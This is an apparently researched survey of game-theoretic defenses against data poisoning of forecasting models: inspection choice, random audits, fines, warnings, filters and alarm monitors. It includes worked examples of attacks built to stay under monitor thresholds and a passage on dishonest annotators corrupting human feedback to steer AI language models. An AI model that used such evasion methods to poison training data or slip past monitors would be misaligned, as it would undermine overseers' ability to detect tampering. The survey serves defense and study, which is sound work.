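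For a two-day forecast, the exact rule is short enough to write down. Wednesday's column of M has entries θ₂ and θ₁θ₂, and Thursday's has θ₁ and θ₁² + θ₂. Comparing their sums of squares shows that the defender should inspect Thursday when

(1 − θ₂)² < 2 + θ₁²

and Wednesday when the inequality runs the other way. (If θ₁ is zero, the days are equally good.) In the running example the two sides are 4 and 4.25, which is why the choice was close.

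The boundary between the two choices is a hyperbola. Alfeld and colleagues found it numerically by testing every pair of weights between −3 and 3 in steps of 0.01, and described the shape as a "bat-wing". When they repeated the test for forecasts of three, four and five days, the shape changed each time and depended on whether the number of days was odd or even.

The last-day rule may suit neural forecasters better, given how sensitive Zhang and colleagues found them to be to their latest inputs. By default, the attackers in that study falsified only the final stretch of the history, because searching a long history for the most damaging positions would have taken too much computation. But a neural network has no fixed matrix M. The effect of a false value depends on the honest values around it, so the best day to inspect can change from one forecast to the next. The equivalence theorem still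 holds for such a model. The singular-value solution does not, but singular values can still give upper bounds on the damage.

### More than one inspection

With two or more inspections, the defender wants to delete the set of columns that makes the largest singular value of the remaining matrix as small as possible. Choosing the best input to inspect, then the next best, and so on, may miss that set. Suppose a linear forecaster has three inputs. A false unit in input A raises Friday's forecast by 1, a false unit in B raises Saturday's by 1, and a false unit in C raises both by 0.64. Choosing one at a time removes C first and then A or B, which leaves a largest singular value of 1, but removing A and B leaves about 0.91.

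With one inspection, the defender should check C. The worst loss is then 1, compared with 1.56 after checking A or B. A lie about C has the smallest effect on its own, but it strengthens the effect of a lie about A or B. With two inspections, the defender should check A and B, which leaves a worst loss of 0.82. If the defender has already checked C, a second inspection cannot reduce the worst loss below 1.

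Checking every combination works for small models. Choosing two of five days to inspect gives only ten pairs. But a forecaster that uses 96 past values and can inspect ten of them has about 11 trillion combinations to check. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, prove that it is NP-hard to choose a given number of columns of a matrix so that their largest singular value is as small as possible, or even to guarantee a value within a factor of 2/√3 (about 15 per cent) of the smallest.

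The proof uses matrices in which each column represents a set of three items. Columns that share no items are orthogonal, so the largest singular value is 1, but a single shared item raises it to at least 2/√3. Finding the best columns would therefore also determine whether some of the sets cover every item exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem. The matrices of AR models have more structure than these, so the result doesn't rule out a fast method for AR models.

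### Visible, imperfect and misjudged inspections

The method assumes that the attacker sees which value the defender inspects, which is realistic in some systems. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) uses the same order of moves for an electricity market. A grid operator first secures some of its measurements, for example by encrypting the sensors, and traders who can see which ones are secure then falsify others. But a defender who can keep the choice secret until the attacker has acted may do better by choosing at random.

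The electricity model also has several attackers, which matters for the limit c. If three attackers each have a limit of 1 and all push in the same direction, the combined falsification can be three times as large as one attacker's, and the loss nine times as large. The best inspection stays the same in that case, because multiplying every possible lie by the same number doesn't change how the inspections rank.

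A wrong guess about the relative limits on the attacker's lies can change which price the defender chooses to inspect. If the attacker can falsify Thursday's price by only half as much as Wednesday's, perhaps because more people watch the latest figure, inspecting Wednesday leaves a worst-case loss of 0.95 and inspecting Thursday leaves 3.25. Wednesday becomes the better choice once the largest possible Thursday lie falls below about 92 per cent of the largest Wednesday lie. Defenders may find it hard to judge the limits this precisely.

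An imperfect check fits the same framework if it shrinks the possible lies instead of removing them. Suppose an inspection only halves the largest lie the attacker can tell about the inspected day. The defender then halves the matching column of M instead of deleting it. The worst loss is 4.14 if the defender inspects Thursday and 4.57 if Wednesday, so Thursday is still the better choice, though it gives less protection than a perfect check would.

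### Other losses and limits

The quadratic limit is convenient, but most of the attackers in the previous section had other kinds of limit, such as the hacker's separate limit for each day. If the attacker can change each price by up to 1 in either direction, the worst attack is always at a corner of the permitted region, where the attacker changes every price by the full 1. In the two-day example, the attacker understates Wednesday's price by 1 and overstates Thursday's by 1, for a loss of 13.81.

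The number of corners doubles with each extra input. Five inputs have 32 corners, which a computer can check instantly. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, show that for large problems, even guaranteeing an answer within a small fixed percentage of the true maximum is NP-hard. They construct a matrix with a column for each point of a network and a row for each link. Choosing +1 or −1 for every point divides the network in two, and the sum of squares is four times the number of links between the parts. Finding the worst attack therefore means finding the division that cuts the most links, which is a well-known hard problem.

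The defender's choice is much easier when the attacker has a total budget, as the gas trader does. The attacker does most harm by spending it all on the value whose column has the largest sum of squares, so the defender should inspect that value. In the two-day example with a total budget of 1, the attacker spends it all on Thursday and causes a loss of 3.81. Inspecting Thursday reduces the loss to 3.25, while inspecting Wednesday leaves it at 3.81 because the attacker wasn't going to falsify that value.

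Hendrickx and Olshevsky mention a conjecture that only three combinations of loss and limit are easy to solve: any of the usual losses with a total budget, a loss equal to the largest error with any of the usual limits, and a quadratic loss with a quadratic limit. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) lists later results showing that many of the other combinations are hard even to approximate. Matrices without negative entries are an exception. If an AR model has no negative weights, M has no negative entries, and the worst attack under separate daily limits is to push every value as far as possible in the same direction.

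Alfeld and colleagues discuss two of the easy combinations. If the defender adds up the absolute errors and the attacker has a total budget, the worst loss is the 1-norm of M, which is the largest column sum of absolute values. If the defender cares only about the largest error and the attacker has the same limit each day, the worst loss is the infinity-norm, which is the largest row sum of absolute values. The 2017 paper swaps the two formulas, but the textbook chapter *Vector and matrix norms* confirms the ones given here.

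Using row sums instead of column sums is an easy mistake to miss in the two-day example, because the largest of each is 2.75 before the defender inspects anything. After an inspection, the two can differ. With a total budget and absolute errors, the correct column sum is 2.5 if the defender inspects Thursday and 2.75 if they inspect Wednesday, so they should inspect Thursday. The row formula gives 1.5 for both, which would make the choice seem not to matter.

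### Choosing a model instead

Alfeld and colleagues also suggest letting the defender choose among several models by picking the one whose worst loss is smallest.

Used alone, this rule favours models whose forecasts don't depend on the data. The loss compares a model's poisoned forecast with its honest forecast, so a model that always predicts the average has a worst loss of zero. Halving both weights in the two-day example, to 0.75 and −0.5, cuts the worst loss with no inspection from 6.92 to 0.89. But it also changes the honest forecasts, from 4 to 2 on the first day and from 2 to −0.5 on the second. If the original weights were right, the defender makes that error whether or not anyone attacks. The defender therefore has to weigh the worst loss against ordinary forecasting error, and the 2017 paper doesn't propose a way to do this.

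## Random inspections, audit budgets and penalties

With the fixed inspections of Alfeld and colleagues, the attacker knows which values are safe to falsify. In the two-day example, a defender who always inspects Thursday leaves Wednesday open and can lose 3.25. If the attacker knows only the chance of each inspection, the defender can cut the worst expected loss to 1.75 with the same resources by inspecting Thursday 54 per cent of the time and Wednesday the other 46 per cent.

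### Choosing the probabilities

Suppose the attacker changes Wednesday's price by w and Thursday's by t, with w² + t² at most 1. If the defender inspects Thursday, only w survives and the loss is 3.25w². If the defender inspects Wednesday, the loss is 3.81t². When the defender inspects Thursday with probability p and Wednesday otherwise, the expected loss is

3.25p·w² + 3.81(1 − p)·t²

The attacker will put the whole lie on the day with the larger coefficient, so the defender should make the coefficients equal. Setting p = 0.54 makes both coefficients 1.75, so the attacker does the same expected damage however they split the lie between the days.

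Publishing these probabilities does not increase the defender's expected loss. An attacker who falsifies Wednesday 54 per cent of the time and Thursday otherwise causes an expected loss of 1.75 whichever day the defender inspects, so keeping p secret could not guarantee a lower loss. However, if the outcome of each draw leaks before the attacker acts, the expected loss is 3.51, which is worse than inspecting Thursday every time.

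The same method works for any linear forecaster. Let D_i be the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry set to zero. Inspecting day i turns the falsification a into D_i a, so the loss is a′D_i M′M D_i a. If the defender inspects day i with probability p_i, the expected loss is a′Sa, where

S = p₁D₁M′MD₁ + p₂D₂M′MD₂ + … + p_dD_dM′MD_d

With the squared lies adding up to at most 1, the worst expected loss is the largest eigenvalue of S.

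Minimising this eigenvalue is a convex problem. The expected loss from any particular lie a is linear in the probabilities, and the worst expected loss is the maximum of these linear functions, which is always convex. To solve the problem with software, the defender minimises a number s, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the matrix sI − S having no negative eigenvalues. This eigenvalue constraint makes the problem a semidefinite program. If the attacker's limit is a′Ca ≤ c², the defender replaces I with C and multiplies the answer by c², which also avoids the matrix square roots that caused trouble with fixed inspections.

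With two inputs and one inspection, the off-diagonal entries of S are zero because only one lie can survive. With three inputs, two lies can survive together. In the earlier forecaster, a false unit in input A raises Friday's forecast by 1, one in B raises Saturday's by 1, and one in C raises both by 0.64. Always checking C leaves a worst loss of 1. The best random policy checks C 56 per cent of the time and A and B 22 per cent each, which lowers the worst expected loss to 0.86. Randomising helps less than with two inputs because the attacker can often combine two lies.

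All these figures are averages. In the two-day example, a defender who happens to inspect Wednesday when the attacker has falsified Thursday loses 3.81, more than the 3.25 that a fixed Thursday inspection guarantees. Someone who makes a forecast every week can accept that risk more easily than someone making a single large decision.

### Coordinating several inspectors

Suppose one clerk tosses a coin to decide whether to check Wednesday's price, and a second clerk tosses another coin for Thursday's. They still average one inspection per forecast, but there is now a one-in-four chance that both check and the same chance that neither does. When neither checks, the two lies reinforce each other. This raises the worst expected loss to 2.62.

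If the clerks tossed a single coin to choose between the days, each day would still have an even chance of inspection, but the worst expected loss would be only 1.91. Changing the odds on the separate coins doesn't help much, because even the best odds that keep the average at one inspection leave a worst expected loss of 2.57.

The loss therefore depends on how often each pair of days goes unchecked, as well as on the chance of inspecting each day. If the defender makes several inspections per forecast, the semidefinite program must include a probability for every combination of days the defender might inspect. The program remains convex, but the number of combinations can be very large.

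### Fines

So far, an attacker caught lying has lost only what the lie would have gained. Now suppose the attacker also pays a fine F when caught, and that an undetected lie gains the attacker exactly as much as the defender loses. The attacker falsifies one day's data by the maximum amount, 1.

Let p be the probability that the defender inspects Thursday. The poisoner gains 3.25 from a lie about Wednesday if the defender inspects Thursday and loses F otherwise, so the lie has no expected gain if 3.25p ≤ F(1 − p). A lie about Thursday has no expected gain if 3.81(1 − p) ≤ Fp. Multiplying the two conditions gives F² ≥ 3.25 × 3.81, so both can hold only if F is at least 3.52. At F = 3.52, the defender deters both lies by inspecting Thursday with probability 0.52. Falsifying both days doesn't avoid the penalty, because the single inspection always finds one of the lies.

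A larger fine allows the defender to inspect less often. A lie worth g stops paying once the chance of inspection reaches g/(g + F), which gives the following figures:

| Fine | Chance of inspecting Wednesday | Chance of inspecting Thursday | Average inspections per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.52 | 48% | 52% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 25% | 28% | 0.52 |
| 35 | 8% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3% | 4% | 0.07 |

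With the larger fines, the defender often inspects nothing, and an attacker who falsifies both days may go undetected on both. Falsifying both days is still not profitable on average, as long as the defender never inspects the same forecast twice. The expected gain can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of S, which can't exceed the sum of S's diagonal entries, and at these probabilities that sum equals the expected fine.

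If each inspection finds a false value only 80 per cent of the time, the smallest fine that works with one inspection per forecast rises from 3.52 to about 5.3. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same detection rate in an example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year. The chance of finding any given deficiency is 32 per cent in one audit but 69 per cent over three. Repeated audits help a forecaster in this way only with false values that stay in the records, and a false input that one audit misses has done its harm before the next.

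### Inspections that the attacker can count

An attacker who falsifies data day by day may notice when the defender has no inspections left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and an opponent counts the inspections and waits for a chance to break the rules. If the inspector can commit to a random strategy, the opponent obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

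The two-day example works the same way. Suppose the fine is 3.52, the defender has one inspection, and the attacker learns whether the defender has checked Wednesday's price before having to report Thursday's. If the defender has checked it, the attacker can lie about Thursday's price without risk. The defender's best policy is now to check Wednesday's price 31 per cent of the time. The attacker reports Wednesday's price honestly and falsifies Thursday's whenever the inspection has been used. The expected loss is 1.17, whereas the same fine would prevent the attack if the attacker couldn't see the inspections. Even a fine of 100 leaves an expected loss of 0.12. The defender can avoid this problem by not revealing whether it checked Wednesday's price until Thursday's report is in.

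When the same people report data repeatedly, the defender can also inspect those with suspicious records more often. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) calculates how much this helps an auditor of computing providers that have put up a deposit. In one example, linking audits to a suspicion score cut the baseline audit rate needed to keep providers honest from 37 per cent to 14.5 per cent. Honest providers' scores fall to zero, so in the long run they face only the baseline rate.

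### Audit games and costly punishment

The calculations above assume that setting a high fine does the defender no harm. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds such harm to the model. Its main example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. Harsh punishments deter them but also create a fearful workplace, which harms the hospital even if it never punishes anyone.

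The defender in this model has n targets, such as record accesses, and can audit one of them. The defender commits to a probability p_i of auditing each target and to a punishment level x between 0 and 1, which costs ax. The attacker sees all this and attacks one target. If the attack is on target i, the payoffs are

Defender: p_i × (payoff if audited) + (1 − p_i) × (payoff if not) − ax

Attacker: p_i × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − p_i) × (payoff if not)

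The attacker's choice of target depends on the defender's policy, so Blocki and colleagues set up one optimisation problem for each of the n targets. The solution to each problem is the defender's best policy among those that make that target the attacker's best response. The defender solves all n problems and uses the policy with the highest payoff. To allow for deterrence, the defender can add a dummy target with payoffs of zero, which represents the attacker's option of doing nothing.

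If x is fixed, each problem is a linear program and easy to solve. When the defender also chooses x, the constraints contain the product of x and p_i, and the problem is no longer convex. The two-day example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each unit of the fine costs the defender 0.3:

| Fine | Expected loss from the attack | Cost of the fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1.76 | 1.71 | 0.53 | 2.24 |
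| Just over 3.52 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A half-sized fine hardly changes the attack, so the defender bears the cost of imposing it for almost no benefit. Someone who started with no fine and tried small increases would conclude that fines don't work. Similarly, Blocki and colleagues rule out a binary search over x because the defender's payoff can have several peaks.

Under the best policy, apart from some special cases, every target that isn't attacked either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the one that is. The algorithm uses this property by sorting the targets and trying each possible dividing line between the two groups. Each division leaves a problem small enough to solve by finding the roots of a polynomial. The algorithm can get as close to the best policy as the defender likes in a reasonable time.

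Blocki and colleagues extended the model to several inspectors in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014). Each inspector can audit at most one target, and some can audit only certain targets, as when managers check only their own staff. The defender fills in a table of the probabilities that each inspector audits each target, with a row for each inspector and a column for each target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, then by a standard theorem the defender can turn the table into a random schedule that never assigns an inspector two targets at once.

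The attacker's choice depends only on each target's total probability of inspection, so the defender can also drop the individual entries and keep only limits on the totals. For example, if only two inspectors can check a group of five targets, the five probabilities can't add up to more than 2. This change made the computation up to three times as fast for audit games and over 100 times as fast for related security games.

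These methods carry over directly to a forecaster only if the attacker falsifies a single value. The gas trader with a total budget does this, but an attacker with a quadratic limit can falsify several values at once. Against such an attacker, schedules that give every day the same chance of inspection can lead to very different losses, as the example of the two clerks showed.

### Budgets for many reporters

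A forecaster may collect data from hundreds of firms or households, each with its own reason to lie. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a similar problem in welfare payments. Applicants report their circumstances, and the agency, which can check only some reports, chooses an audit probability for each kind of claim.

In the simplest example from Das and colleagues, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment and is audited pays a penalty of 4. Lying raises the payment by 1, so applicants gain from it only if the audit probability is below one quarter. At exactly one quarter, they are indifferent. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the agency, whereas the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes they do whatever is best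 for it. The agency's payoff per applicant is therefore 0.25 at one quarter and nearly 1.88 just above it. No policy is exactly optimal, because any audit probability above one quarter could be lowered slightly and still deter lying, but the agency loses little by choosing one just above one quarter.

The audit budget has to be larger than the number of audits the agency expects to carry out. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and the agency can adjust its audit probabilities after seeing the claims. If everyone is honest, 500 claim the higher payment, and auditing a quarter of them takes about 125 audits. But if the agency has a budget for only 125 audits and all 1,000 applicants claim the higher payment, each has a one-in-eight chance of an audit, and lying is profitable for all of them. The agency needs a budget for more than 250 audits to rule out this outcome, even though it will use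 only half of them if the policy works.

Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never makes the agency worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit probabilities and keep the same incentives. This assumes that punishing does not reduce the agency's own payoff, an assumption that Blocki and colleagues drop.

### Warnings before an audit

A defender can also get more out of a limited number of audits by warning people that they may be audited. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a hospital's record system. When an employee makes a suspicious request, the system can show a warning that the access may be investigated. The employee then decides whether to proceed, and the hospital audits some of the requests later.

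In one of their payoff settings, an attacker who opens a record gains 400 without an audit and loses 2,000 with one. The hospital gains 100 if it audits the attack and loses 400 if it doesn't. The attacker has no expected gain once the chance of an audit reaches one in six. If the hospital can audit only one request in ten and gives no warnings, the attacker goes ahead with an expected gain of 160, and the hospital's expected loss is 350.

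Now suppose the hospital shows a warning for 60 per cent of requests and carries out all its audits on those requests. After a warning, the chance of an audit is one in six, so the attacker expects no gain from continuing and quits. For the other 40 per cent, the attacker sees no warning, opens the record and escapes an audit. The hospital's expected loss falls to 160 with no extra audits. The attacker still expects to gain 160, so the warnings don't make this kind of record a less attractive target.

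An attacker might quit at each warning and try again until none appears. Yan and colleagues respond that quitting exposes the attacker, and they reserve 1 or 5 per cent of the audit budget for people who quit and then return. A bigger problem is that warnings also deter honest employees. At the medical center that supplied the data, 18.6 per cent of users who saw a warning quit. If losing these users does too much harm, the best policy is to send no warnings.

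Yan and colleagues tested the method on logs from 56 working days, with about 460 alerts a day. It improved the hospital's expected payoff by 3 to 77 per cent over the same kind of audit without warnings. The gain was largest when the hospital could do 70 audits a day and losing honest users did it little harm. These figures were calculated for a perfectly rational attacker, using payoffs that a specialist helped to set, so they don't measure how many real intruders a warning would stop.

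In *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) think it unrealistic to assume that the defender can predict the attacker's behaviour. In their model, the attacker returns many times and gains from an attack even when an audit follows, so a warning alone doesn't stop the attacker. In one version, the defender audits if and only if they send a warning. In another, a warning only makes an audit more likely.

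The defender bases the chance of a warning on what both sides did in the previous round. Chen and colleagues choose these chances with a "zero-determinant" strategy, which lets one player in a repeated game fix a linear relation between both players' long-run average payoffs. Within certain limits, the defender can use it to hold the attacker's average gain at a low level whatever the attacker does. The method worked in simulations. The defender must still know what an attack is worth to the attacker and how much an audit takes away. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating both from past cases.

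### Random filters

Defenders who can't verify suspicious values sometimes delete them. This takes fewer resources than an audit but also discards honest data. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) models a filter that removes every training point farther than a chosen distance from the centre of the data. The attacker adds false points, which do more harm the farther they are from the centre.

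If the filter is fixed, the attacker puts the false points just inside its edge. The defender then wants to tighten it slightly, and the attacker moves the points further in. Eventually, tightening the filter removes so much honest data that the defender would rather switch it off, and the attacker can move the points back out.

Ou and Samavi say they prove that the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither side randomises, but in their proposition they call such an equilibrium only "very unlikely". The exception arises when adding false points stops being worthwhile at exactly the same distance as tightening the filter. They do show that an equilibrium with random choices exists.

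In that equilibrium, the defender randomizes among several filters so that false points at the edge of each filter do the same expected harm. Suppose a point at the edge of a loose filter does twice as much harm as one at the edge of a strict filter. The point at the loose edge survives only when the defender uses the loose filter, so using that filter half the time equalizes the expected harm.

Ou and Samavi tested random filtering on 4,601 emails, training a spam classifier on 70 per cent of them and letting the attacker control 20 per cent of the training data. Choosing randomly between a filter that removed 5.8 per cent of the training points and one that removed 15.7 per cent gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent, and choosing among three filters gave 86.1 per cent. Both beat every fixed filter they tried. Adding a fourth or fifth filter made little difference. They estimated the harm and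 chose the probabilities using the fixed filters' results on the same emails, so the method might do worse on new data.

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, consider data that arrive in many rounds. The defender trims the most extreme values in each round, and the attacker can see the previous round's trimming threshold. In a single round, both sides do best by being aggressive. Over many rounds, both may gain if the attacker adds milder false values and the defender deletes less honest data.

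A "Tit-for-tat" policy trims data lightly until its quality falls too far, then trims heavily forever. It can deter the attacker only if the defender notices breaches often enough. Suppose the attacker values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, and the defender misses half of all breaches. Restraint is then worthwhile if it gives the attacker at least 18 per cent of what a breach would gain per round. Noisy data can trigger the heavy trimming by accident, so an "Elastic" policy instead adjusts the trimming threshold a little each round.

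In one test, a classifier reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on clean data and 95.5 per cent when the data included many false values and the defender accepted everything. Fixed trimming lowered accuracy to about 95 per cent. Tit-for-tat raised it to 96.1 per cent and the two Elastic versions to 95.6 and 95.7 per cent, so the gains were small. In separate clustering tests, accepting everything worked best when no more than 1 per cent of the values were false. The main tests matched each policy with the attacker predicted by its theory. This favours Tit-for-tat, because its predicted attacker holds back. Fu and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't always hold back and found that they gained less from their false values.

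### Auditing feedback for AI models

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using random audits to protect the training of AI language models. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, often from paid annotators who pick the better of two answers. A dishonest annotator can push the model towards bad behaviour with false ratings, and developers can't afford to recheck every rating.

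In the proposed game, the developer commits to an audit policy and the attacker chooses which ratings to corrupt. The developer might audit by relabelling some ratings, comparing annotators with each other, or checking the examples that influence the model most. Kim and colleagues don't expect attackers to know the whole policy, but annotators may learn which kinds of work tend to be audited. The researchers still assume a well-informed attacker as a precaution, and argue that audits should be random because attackers can exploit any predictable pattern.

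This is a proposal without experiments. Kim and colleagues leave building test systems to future work and list several obstacles, including annotators who work together and the difficulty of estimating how much harm each false rating does. Another difficulty is that the attacker in a standard security game picks one target, and the payoffs depend only on whether the defender protects it. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can shift a model's answers by corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the feedback, which in a large dataset means the combined effect of many ratings. An audit policy here would have to account for combinations of lies, as a forecaster's does.

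## Monitors that decide when to audit

An audit takes time and money even if it finds nothing, so defenders often use a cheaper test to decide when to audit. A monitor compares incoming data with the forecaster's own predictions and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The defender then audits the suspicious values. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the damage an attacker can do undetected, but it also causes more false alarms, each of which may lead to an unnecessary audit.

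### What a monitor adds to an inspection

In the two-day example, suppose the stock's price was 3.5 below average on Monday and 1 below on Tuesday. The model then predicts the honest prices exactly, 2 for Wednesday and 4 for Thursday. If someone falsely adds w to Wednesday's price and t to Thursday's, Wednesday's price differs from its prediction by w. Thursday's differs by t − 1.5w, because the false Wednesday price also changes the prediction for Thursday.

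Suppose ordinary daily shocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the squares of the two misses add up to more than c². An attack then causes no alarm if

w² + (t − 1.5w)² ≤ c²

This constraint on the attacker is quadratic, so the singular-value method for choosing inspections also gives the largest undetected loss. Unpoisoned data exceed the threshold with probability e^(−c²/2), so the false-alarm rate determines c².

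| False alarms | Worst loss, no inspection | Worst loss, inspecting Wednesday | Worst loss, inspecting Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forecast in 10 | 24.5 | 17.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.1 | 35.1 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.6 | 52.7 | 13.8 |

A defender who wants a hundred times fewer false alarms has to accept three times the damage. (The figures would change somewhat if shocks had moved the honest prices away from their predictions.)

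The monitor also makes it much clearer which day to inspect. Under a plain limit on the size of the lies, inspecting Thursday was only slightly better than inspecting Wednesday. With the monitor, inspecting Thursday leaves about a quarter of the loss. A false Wednesday price affects both Wednesday's and Thursday's misses, while a false Thursday price affects only its own because no later price has arrived. The monitor therefore protects older values more, so the defender can save the inspection for the latest one.

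Some audits still have to be random. If the defender audits only after alarms, a lie that causes no alarm will never be inspected, so no fine will deter it.

### Adding up weak evidence

One poor prediction may mean nothing, but several in a row may be a sign of trouble. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, equips the defender with a monitor that the statistician Mike West published in 1986. Each day, it compares the current model with an alternative model by computing a ratio called a Bayes factor:

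H_t = (probability of today's value under the current model) / (probability under the alternative)

A small H_t means that the current model predicted the day badly. The monitor then combines the days:

V_t = H_t × min(1, V_(t−1))

V_t equals the smallest product of Bayes factors over any run of days ending today. The defender accepts the model until V_t falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the alternative predicts the same price as the current model but with three times the standard deviation. If the current model's standard deviation is 1, a perfect prediction gives H = 3, a miss of 2 gives 0.51 and a miss of 3 gives 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, a single miss of 3 raises an alarm. Three successive misses of 2 take V from 1 to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.13, so the alarm comes on the third day. The min(1, …) in the formula stops a long run of good predictions from raising V so high that it would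 hide later problems.

The defender has to choose the alternative carefully, because with this one any miss smaller than 1.57 counts in the current model's favour, even if the misses all have the same sign. A defender worried about a small but persistent bias could instead use a CUSUM monitor, which keeps a running total of the misses in each direction, subtracts a fixed allowance from each total every day, and raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold.

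### Attacks on the decision

Naveiro's attacker aims to change the defender's decision, whereas earlier attackers aimed to change the forecast itself. In one example, an advertising company can pay 100 to place an advertisement on a web page, and each visitor who sees it is worth 0.95. The company should buy the advertisement if it expects more than about 105 visitors. Without tampering, the forecast is about 80. An insider adds fake visits during the 20 time steps before the decision without triggering the monitor's alarm. The forecast rises above 105, so the company buys the advertisement and loses money.

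In the second example, a supermarket uses 70 days of sales figures to decide how much of a product to stock for the weekend. With honest data, the best order is 136 units. The attacker can falsify the last three weeks of sales and wants the order to be no higher than 116. (Naveiro describes this as a cut of at least 20 per cent, but it is about 15 per cent.)

Naveiro computed two attacks on the supermarket. The first made the smallest possible change to the sales figures, measured by the sum of squares, and the second took the monitor into account. Both reduced the order to 116, but only the first set off the monitor.

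Limiting the size of a lie is therefore a poor substitute for limiting how suspicious it looks. In the two-day example, too, the most harmful attack whose squared lies add up to 1 produces misses whose squares add up to 3.5. A defender who assumes that attackers make small changes may prepare for the wrong attack, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the data haven't been poisoned.

Naveiro's attacker has full knowledge of the defender's model, data and aims. The search for the best attack was approximate, and the results come from single examples, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

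In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) measured how much attacks on forecasts cost the people who rely on those forecasts. In demand response, a factory shifts production to the hours when it expects electricity to be cheap. The attackers falsified the inputs to a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices, such as expected wind and solar output. They used a repulsive attack and an attractive one, which pulled the forecast toward a mirror image of the day's prices so that expensive hours looked cheap.

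The repulsive attack caused two to three times as much forecasting error as the mirror attack but cost the factories less. It tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together, which hardly affects the schedule because the cheapest hours stay the cheapest.

Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in the inputs. At that level, all four simulated industrial processes kept more than 90 per cent of their savings from demand response. Under the mirror attack, the results for November 2024 were:

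| Process | Savings without an attack | Cost of an attack that is hard to notice | Cost of an attack five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The largest attack would have left the aluminium plant worse off than running at a constant rate. In a separate test covering all of 2024, a flexible factory still benefited from demand response in summer under the largest attack, but its savings fell to around zero in winter. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that is hard to reverse.

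A more skilful attacker may cause higher costs than these, since Kortmann and Cramer describe the mirror attack as rather simple. They also decided which attacks were hard to notice by looking at graphs, and didn't test a statistical monitor.

A defender who uses forecasting error to choose what to inspect may therefore inspect the wrong value. Suppose the defender in the two-day example plans to sell some shares on either Friday or Saturday, whichever has the higher forecast. This choice depends only on the difference between the two forecasts. A one-unit error in Wednesday's price changes that difference by 0.5, and a one-unit error in Thursday's changes it by 0.25. If the attacker can falsify either price by the same amount, this defender should inspect Wednesday's price.

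### Choosing the alarm threshold

The threshold is a move in the game, because the attacker can adapt to it. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) studies a defender with many detectors and an attacker who can compromise two road intersections. The defender's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the impact of the attack. Choosing each detector's threshold to account for the attacker's best response led to much lower losses than using the same threshold for all of them. The tailored thresholds sometimes caused slightly more false alarms, but they greatly reduced the impact of attacks.

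Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, let the defender draw the threshold at random. The attacker knows the possible thresholds but not the one in use, and gains nothing if the monitor raises an alarm. The defender's cost is

(cost of a false alarm) / τ + undetected damage

where τ is the average time between false alarms.

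For example, suppose a false alarm costs 100. A strict threshold causes one every 10 days and a loose threshold one every 50 days, so false alarms cost 10 or 2 a day. A small attack does damage of 5 a day and escapes both thresholds, while a large one does damage of 12 but escapes only the loose threshold. The defender's daily costs are:

| | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 15 | 10 |
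| Loose threshold | 7 | 14 |

If the defender always uses the strict threshold, the attacker chooses the small attack and the defender loses 15. If the threshold is always loose, the attacker chooses the large attack and the defender loses 14. Using the strict threshold 58 per cent of the time reduces the expected loss to 11.67, because the large attack fails so often that the attacker gains no more from it than from the small one.

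Umsonst and colleagues have the two sides move simultaneously, but a defender who commits in advance to the odds of each action does equally well. The attacker's choice doesn't affect the defender's loss from false alarms, and the rest of the defender's loss is exactly the attacker's gain. The game therefore has the same solution as a zero-sum game, and the defender can find the best odds with a linear program.

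Randomising isn't always worthwhile. With several thresholds to choose from, Umsonst and colleagues prove that the defender has a random equilibrium strategy if and only if

(false-alarm cost at the second-loosest threshold) ≤ (false-alarm cost at the loosest) + (expected damage at the loosest)

In the example, the condition holds because 10 ≤ 2 + 12. If the defender thinks an attacker is only 50% likely to exist, the expected damage falls from 12 to 6. The condition then fails, and the defender should always use the loose threshold.

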